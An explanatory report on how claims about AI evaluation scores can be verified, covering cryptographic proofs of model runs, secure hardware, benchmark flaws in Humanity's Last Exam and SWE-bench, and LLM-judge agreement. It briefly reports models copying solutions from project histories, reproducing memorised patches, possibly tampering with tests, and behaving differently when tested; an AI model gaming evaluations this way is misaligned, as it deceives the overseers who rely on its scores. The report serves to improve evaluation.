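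Solving a famous math problem used to be good evidence that somebody had understood something new, because people could hardly do it without a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the idea and teaching it. If an AI can produce a 17-million-line proof that nobody has read, a solution no longer guarantees that any person understands more than before.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections would not hold up over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he pointed out that ideas of proof and understanding have changed before. His example was the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen's employer sells AI, but his example is fair.

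The Riemann proof offers some support to both sides. Within two days, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, so people were trying to understand the proof and AI was helping them. But the unfinished guide reduced the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims without fully proving any of them. Mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem after a day, but working out why it is true will take much longer. De Millo and colleagues were right that mathematicians want more from a proof than confirmation that it is correct, although they were wrong to think that nobody would believe an unreadable one.

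### Proving that a model earned its score

Part of an evaluation claim describes a computation, namely that a certain model, given certain questions, produced certain answers. A developer can prove this with cryptography and still keep the model secret. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated such a method on a sample of real models. In outline, it works like this:

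1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A commitment is like a sealed envelope. Nobody can see inside, and the developer can't change the contents later.
2. The developer runs the model on a public set of questions.
3. The developer generates a proof that the committed weights produced these answers.
4. Anyone can check the proof with a short program and compare the answers with the correct ones.

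*ZKBoost* (2026) sets out the properties that zero-knowledge proofs need. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof, a dishonest one has almost no chance of doing so, and the proof reveals nothing about the secret except that the claim is true.

Someone can check a computation without repeating it. Large models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and there is a classic shortcut for checking the results. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each table has 1,000 rows and columns. Ordinary multiplication would take a billion steps. The checker can instead flip 1,000 coins to make a random list r of zeros and ones, then compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about three million steps. If C is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time. Twenty rounds with fresh coin flips would miss the error less than one time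 in a million. Practical systems use more elaborate versions of this idea and also hide the numbers.

Generating the proof is the slow part. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam would take 26 days. The leading models are much larger, and they may write far longer answers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described the computation as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

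Secure hardware requires much less computation than formal proof. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. The chip then signs a report that identifies the program and the model, and readers check the signature against the chip maker's public key. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of under 7% for most typical queries.

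A signed report is closer to testimony than to proof, because it depends on the chip maker's honesty and on nobody having stolen the signing key. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built a device for under $1,000 that intercepts the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and they used it to extract such keys. An AI company that owns the server has the access it needs to attach one, so a report is more believable when the machine is in somebody else's building.

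Many cryptographic proofs rely on mathematical problems that experts believe nobody can solve quickly. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show that the experts can be wrong.

### What a proven score leaves open

Even if these methods were cheap and perfectly secure, they would cover only some of the seven parts of an evaluation claim.

| Part of the claim | What a developer could prove | What people would still have to judge |
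|---|---|---|
| Model version | The committed model gave the answers | Whether customers get the same model |
| Surrounding software | Which program ran | Whether its settings were reasonable |
| Questions | They match a published list | Whether they are any good |
| Number of attempts | How many the proven run contained | Whether there were other runs |
| Grader | Which program graded the answers | Whether it marks them correctly |
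| Score | The arithmetic | Nothing |
| Conclusion drawn | Nothing | Whether the test supports it |

A developer could still run a test ten times and prove only the best result. Models choose their words partly at random, so scores can vary even though each run is genuine. An outsider can prevent this by choosing the questions and the random numbers after the developer has committed to a model. The developer would also have to announce every commitment, because otherwise it could make ten and disclose only one.

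It is harder to prove that test questions didn't leak into a model's training data. *ZKBoost* describes a way to prove that a model came from a particular set of training data without revealing either. In principle, a developer could also prove that the test questions weren't in that data. But the method is for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and training a leading language model takes far more computation. A proof that the exact questions were missing also wouldn't rule out close paraphrases.

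Proving a model's score on a test cannot establish the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a company proves that its model solved 83% of 200 programming problems. An employer who wants to know whether the model can do a junior programmer's job cannot tell from this proof whether the problems resemble that job. The problems may leave out reading other people's code, asking what a customer meant and noticing that a request is a bad idea.

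This is the same informal step that De Millo and colleagues described, from what people want to a specification. For the Riemann hypothesis, the step was small because mathematicians already agreed on an exact definition and could compare it with the one in Lean. Nobody has an exact definition of a junior programmer's work, so the employer would have to give the model some of that work and have someone who knows the job judge the results.

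## What automated testing establishes without witnesses

Most published AI scores come from automated tests in which a program or another model grades the answers and nobody watches, with no formal proof or human judge. Eriksson and colleagues point out that people define the tasks, the data and the measure of success before the test runs. The score therefore depends on those decisions.

### One test, step by step

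Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains how the company runs HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question revision of Humanity's Last Exam by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI.

1. The harness loads the questions. Every model faces the same 1,000, of which 272 come with a picture. Artificial Analysis decided to give models that can't read pictures only the text, and to grade them on all 1,000 anyway. If such a model needed every picture, it could score at most 72.8%.
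2. It prompts the model. Each question comes with the same instructions, written by the test's makers, which ask for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Artificial Analysis chose how much randomness to allow in the model's wording, but uses a different setting if the developer recommends one.
3. It collects the answers. When a connection fails, the harness tries again, up to 30 times. Staff review any question that still fails, and don't publish results that technical faults have spoiled. If a company's service blocks a question, however, the score may fall, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial.
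4. It grades the answers. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna compares each one with a reference answer, always under the same instructions. People wrote the reference answers and chose the grader.
5. It averages the grades. The program does the sum correctly every time, but someone decided to count every question equally and allow one attempt at each.
6. It reports the score, ideally with an error margin. For a score of 70%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000), or 2.8 points either way. Someone has to decide which uncertainties to include. This margin covers only chance, and would be just as narrow if a tenth of the reference answers were wrong.

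Automated testing guarantees that every model goes through the same procedure. Nobody can quietly give a favorite a second try, and fatigue doesn't affect the grading. But if the software that runs the test has a fault, it repeats that fault every time. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS staff found and fixed several faults in the software they used to run a programming test, then checked their setup by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

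The rule for combining attempts can change a score more than most faults do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, grouped into families of four similar prompts. The five best models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They scored 100% when one success per family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on all four prompts. All three results are accurate, but a customer who needs the model to work every day should ask for the lowest.

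### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its grader passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 600 right, and the grader passes 540 of those. It also passes 20 of the 400 wrong answers. The harness reports 560 correct answers, or 56%:

reported score = true score × 0.90 + (1 − true score) × 0.05

Adding more questions doesn't correct the score. With 1,000 questions, the usual margin of error gives a range of about 53% to 59%, which already excludes the true score. With 100,000 questions, the range narrows to between 55.7% and 56.3%, so readers become more confident in the wrong number.

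The same grader would report a score of 13.5% for a weak model whose true score is 10%, and 81.5% for a strong model whose true score is 90%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 80 points to 68. The ranking can be wrong if the grader's error rates differ between models. If the grader failed only 4% of one model's right answers because of that model's style, the model would score 59.6%, which is 3.6 points higher than an equally good rival.

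Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion by calculating (0.56 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 60%. But to learn those rates, someone has to regrade a sample of the answers by a more reliable method, usually with help from people who know the subject.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Even a perfect grader will fail a correct answer if the reference answer is wrong. One question in Humanity's Last Exam was about a way of speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to work out how often the second model should accept the drafts if the same model does both jobs. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, but the reference answer was less than 100%, because computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences. A model that answered 100% would have lost the point.

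Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts reviewed each question, several models tried it eight times, and in-house experts decided whether it was sound. If a question seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose the final version. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the corrected questions had errors only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

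Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision. GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on questions where the experts had corrected the problem or the answer. But the seven models with detailed results stayed in the same order, except that the revision broke one tie. Someone could therefore have used the old scores to choose between models, but those scores understated how many expert questions AI could answer.

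Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, but the Qwen model in the detailed results gained about as much as its rivals. A bigger concern is that they used models to help find the suspicious questions and to generate some of the corrections. If an expert accepted a wrong answer that the leading models all gave, those models' scores would still rise. The HLE-Diamond team asked research communities for help with its own revision, so comparing the two revisions question by question would be a useful check.

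### Programming tests that failed correct programs

Programming tests seem to avoid this problem because a computer can run the answer. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and asks for a patch, or code change, that fixes the bug. The benchmark's software runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the bug is gone and others check that everything else still works, and the patch has to pass them all. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

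Many faults survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that was missing from the bug report. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so correct patches that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features, as when a report described one bug but the tests covered three.

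The audit covered only problems that models found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If those 82 were impossible to solve, a model could honestly score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

An automated harness accepts a memorized patch like any other, so a model can pass a test without working out the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that it had seen the answers in training. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. All three could reproduce the original patch or the exact wording of some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash recited one patch after seeing only the task's ID.

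OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. A day later, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from it. The most common fault was overly lenient tests that barely checked whether the patch worked. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) had already described one cause of this in the older benchmark. The harness ran only the test files that the project had changed along with its own fix, so a patch that broke something elsewhere could pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) proposes strengthening the tests by writing plausible but wrong patches that pass them, then adding tests that reject those patches.

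In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks were broken. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but even the lower of the audit's two counts of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

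Outsiders can't easily correct old scores for these faults. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks were broken. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with the results of manual reviews, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers and a second score on the cleaner questions. Outsiders could then dispute individual decisions and recalculate the scores.

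Artificial Analysis now uses two other programming tests. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, each task's tests run in a separate area that the model can't reach, so it can't tamper with them. In FrontierCode 2.0, the model must write changes that a project's maintainers would accept. Attempts are graded with hidden tests and a list of criteria, and an attempt gets a zero if the model looked up the solution. Careful tasks take a lot of work to make, so there are fewer of them. Terminal-Bench has only 66, so a 60% score has a margin of error of about 12 points. A model judges some of FrontierCode's criteria, so its scores can contain a different kind of grader error.

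### How often models and people agree

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents and engineers reviewed the same 286 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. The agents judged 200 of them broken and the engineers 249, but neither count includes faults that the filter missed. When the agents named a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it 74% of the time. The agents were worse at noticing lenient tests, which they found in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while the engineers chose them as the most common fault in 9.4%.

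Replacing a grader is another way to see how much it matters. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that graded three tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on its overall index moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. This is only mildly reassuring because the index averages many tests. If a test counts for 10% of the index, as HLE-Diamond now does, a ten-point change in its score moves the index by only one point. Artificial Analysis says it chose the new grader partly because it agrees strongly with human judgement, but didn't give the rate of agreement in its announcement.

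Models may also favor answers from their own family. To reduce this bias in a test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one judge from the panel decides each check, so using a panel spreads out any favoritism but doesn't correct individual mistakes.

### A proposal to do without human ratings

Graders have the least to check an answer against when no reference answer exists, for example when a model tries to comfort someone. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (May 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate such conversations without relying on human ratings. They put the correlation between human raters at only about 0.45, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They therefore wanted people to trust the evaluation because of how it was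 built, which they call "trust-by-construction".

They began with nine handwritten scales, such as whether a model holds back advice when the user wants to be heard. They dropped two that largely duplicated others. Then Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed changes, and a program kept a change only if it raised the product of four numbers between 0 and 1:

fitness = discrimination × reliability × transfer × orthogonality

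The four numbers measure how well the scales separate good models from bad ones, give the same result when repeated, work on new topics and avoid duplicating each other. Multiplying the numbers makes it hard to raise the product by sacrificing one of them. Four values of 0.8 give 0.41, but three perfect values and one of 0.2 give only 0.2. The program added four new scales and stopped when further changes no longer helped.

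None of the four numbers measures whether anybody feels comforted. A scale that counted the word "sorry" might separate the models, give identical results when repeated, work on new topics and duplicate no other scale. The case for trusting the scores therefore depends mainly on three further checks, which Huang and colleagues call certificates.

| Certificate | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
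| Reliability | Judge models from different families rank the tested models alike | Consistency of 0.91, where 1 is perfect |
| Cross-instrument replication | The findings return with judges other than the main one | Correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 for single judges, and about 0.84 for five together |
| Historical-footprint calibration | The scores reproduce a known order of ability across a 17-month gap | Correlations of 0.37 to 0.62 |

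Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the first two certificates are not fully independent because they use the same five judges. The rise to 0.84 may also be mostly arithmetic, since averaging cancels out the judges' separate mistakes but not the ones they share. When *k* judges correlate with one another at *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of their average as *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is 0.84 for five judges at 0.52.

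By the same formula, five human raters who correlate at 0.45 would reach 0.80. Comparing a panel of five models with individual people therefore exaggerates the models' advantage. Huang and colleagues argue that people's disagreements follow identity and culture and so don't average away. If so, a consistent panel of models may just be consistently reflecting one group's views.

The third certificate relies on a known order of models by general ability. This is a weak check, because the main finding is that models' ability to hold back advice doesn't reliably improve with their general ability.

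Still, some of the findings look solid. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for holding back advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average of all nine original scales fell by only 0.32. When the researchers told GPT-5 to listen and not advise, its score rose by 3.46 points according to the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by 1.67 and 1.50 according to two other judges. The judges agreed on the direction, but a reader who saw only the main judge's number would have thought the effect about twice as large as the other two judges found.

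Two other checks are more convincing than the certificates because they don't depend only on the judges' agreement. In a simpler count based on wording, GPT-5 offered unrequested advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1. The researchers also tested artificial examples designed to behave in known ways, and the scores matched 13 of 16 predictions. Experimenters who know the right answer beforehand can discover a mistake that every judge makes.

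### When the judges share a mistake

Agreement among judges can't reveal a mistake they share. Suppose five judges each wrongly approve 20% of bad replies, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority approves 5.8% of bad replies, and the judges are unanimous on 33%. Now suppose half of each judge's mistakes come from a shared weakness for long, warm replies, so that all five approve the same 10% of bad replies. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority now approves 11% of bad replies and the judges are unanimous on 60%, so both the error rate and the rate of agreement have nearly doubled.

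Huang and colleagues applied their scales to 74 real conversations between people seeking support and people offering it. The other judges' scores correlated with the main judge's at 0.75 to 0.85, but the judges' combined scores correlated with the participants' own ratings at only about 0.40, based on 64 of the conversations. A different measure that allows for tied ratings gave 0.15.

Random variation in the human ratings would lower the correlation even if the judges were right. If people and judges were measuring the same quality, with reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.84, the correlation should be about √(0.45 × 0.84), or 0.61. With 64 conversations, the 95% range around the observed correlation of 0.40 is about 0.17 to 0.59. So random variation probably isn't the whole explanation, although this estimate is rough because the two reliabilities come from other conversations. The judges seem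 to be measuring something related to, but different from, what the participants valued.

Agreement among automated judges can't replace outside witnesses when the judges may share errors. Huang and colleagues write that their certificates are "not a replacement for a same-rubric human pilot", meaning a trial in which people use the same scales. Automated judges are still very useful for repeating a measurement that people have checked. The full study compared 49 models in about 17,800 judged conversations for roughly $541, or three cents each. No panel of counsellors could judge that many conversations at that price.

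### Witnesses, proofs and automated tests compared

A developer could combine the three methods. An automated test can cover thousands of questions, a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model gave the answers, and outside experts can check a random sample of the questions and grades.

| | Witnessing | Formal proof | Automated testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | What happened in the runs that people observed or repeated | That a statement follows from stated rules | That a fixed procedure gave this score on these questions |
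| What it assumes | The witnesses are competent, honest and independent | The statement means what people think it means, and the proof checker works | The questions, reference answers, grader and harness are sound |
| Who can check it | Anyone who can repeat the test or question the witnesses | Anyone with the proof and a suitable computer | Anyone with the model, the questions and the harness |
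| How it fails | Witnesses share a mistake, see a staged event or protect someone | The proof is about the wrong statement, or exploits a bug in the checker | Every run repeats the same fault, answers leak, or the model behaves differently when tested |
| What it costs | Experts' time, such as two days for 30 specialists to grade 39 proofs | Years of work to write a long proof by hand or days with AI, then hours to check it | As little as three cents per judged conversation, but far more to audit, such as five engineers for each suspicious task |
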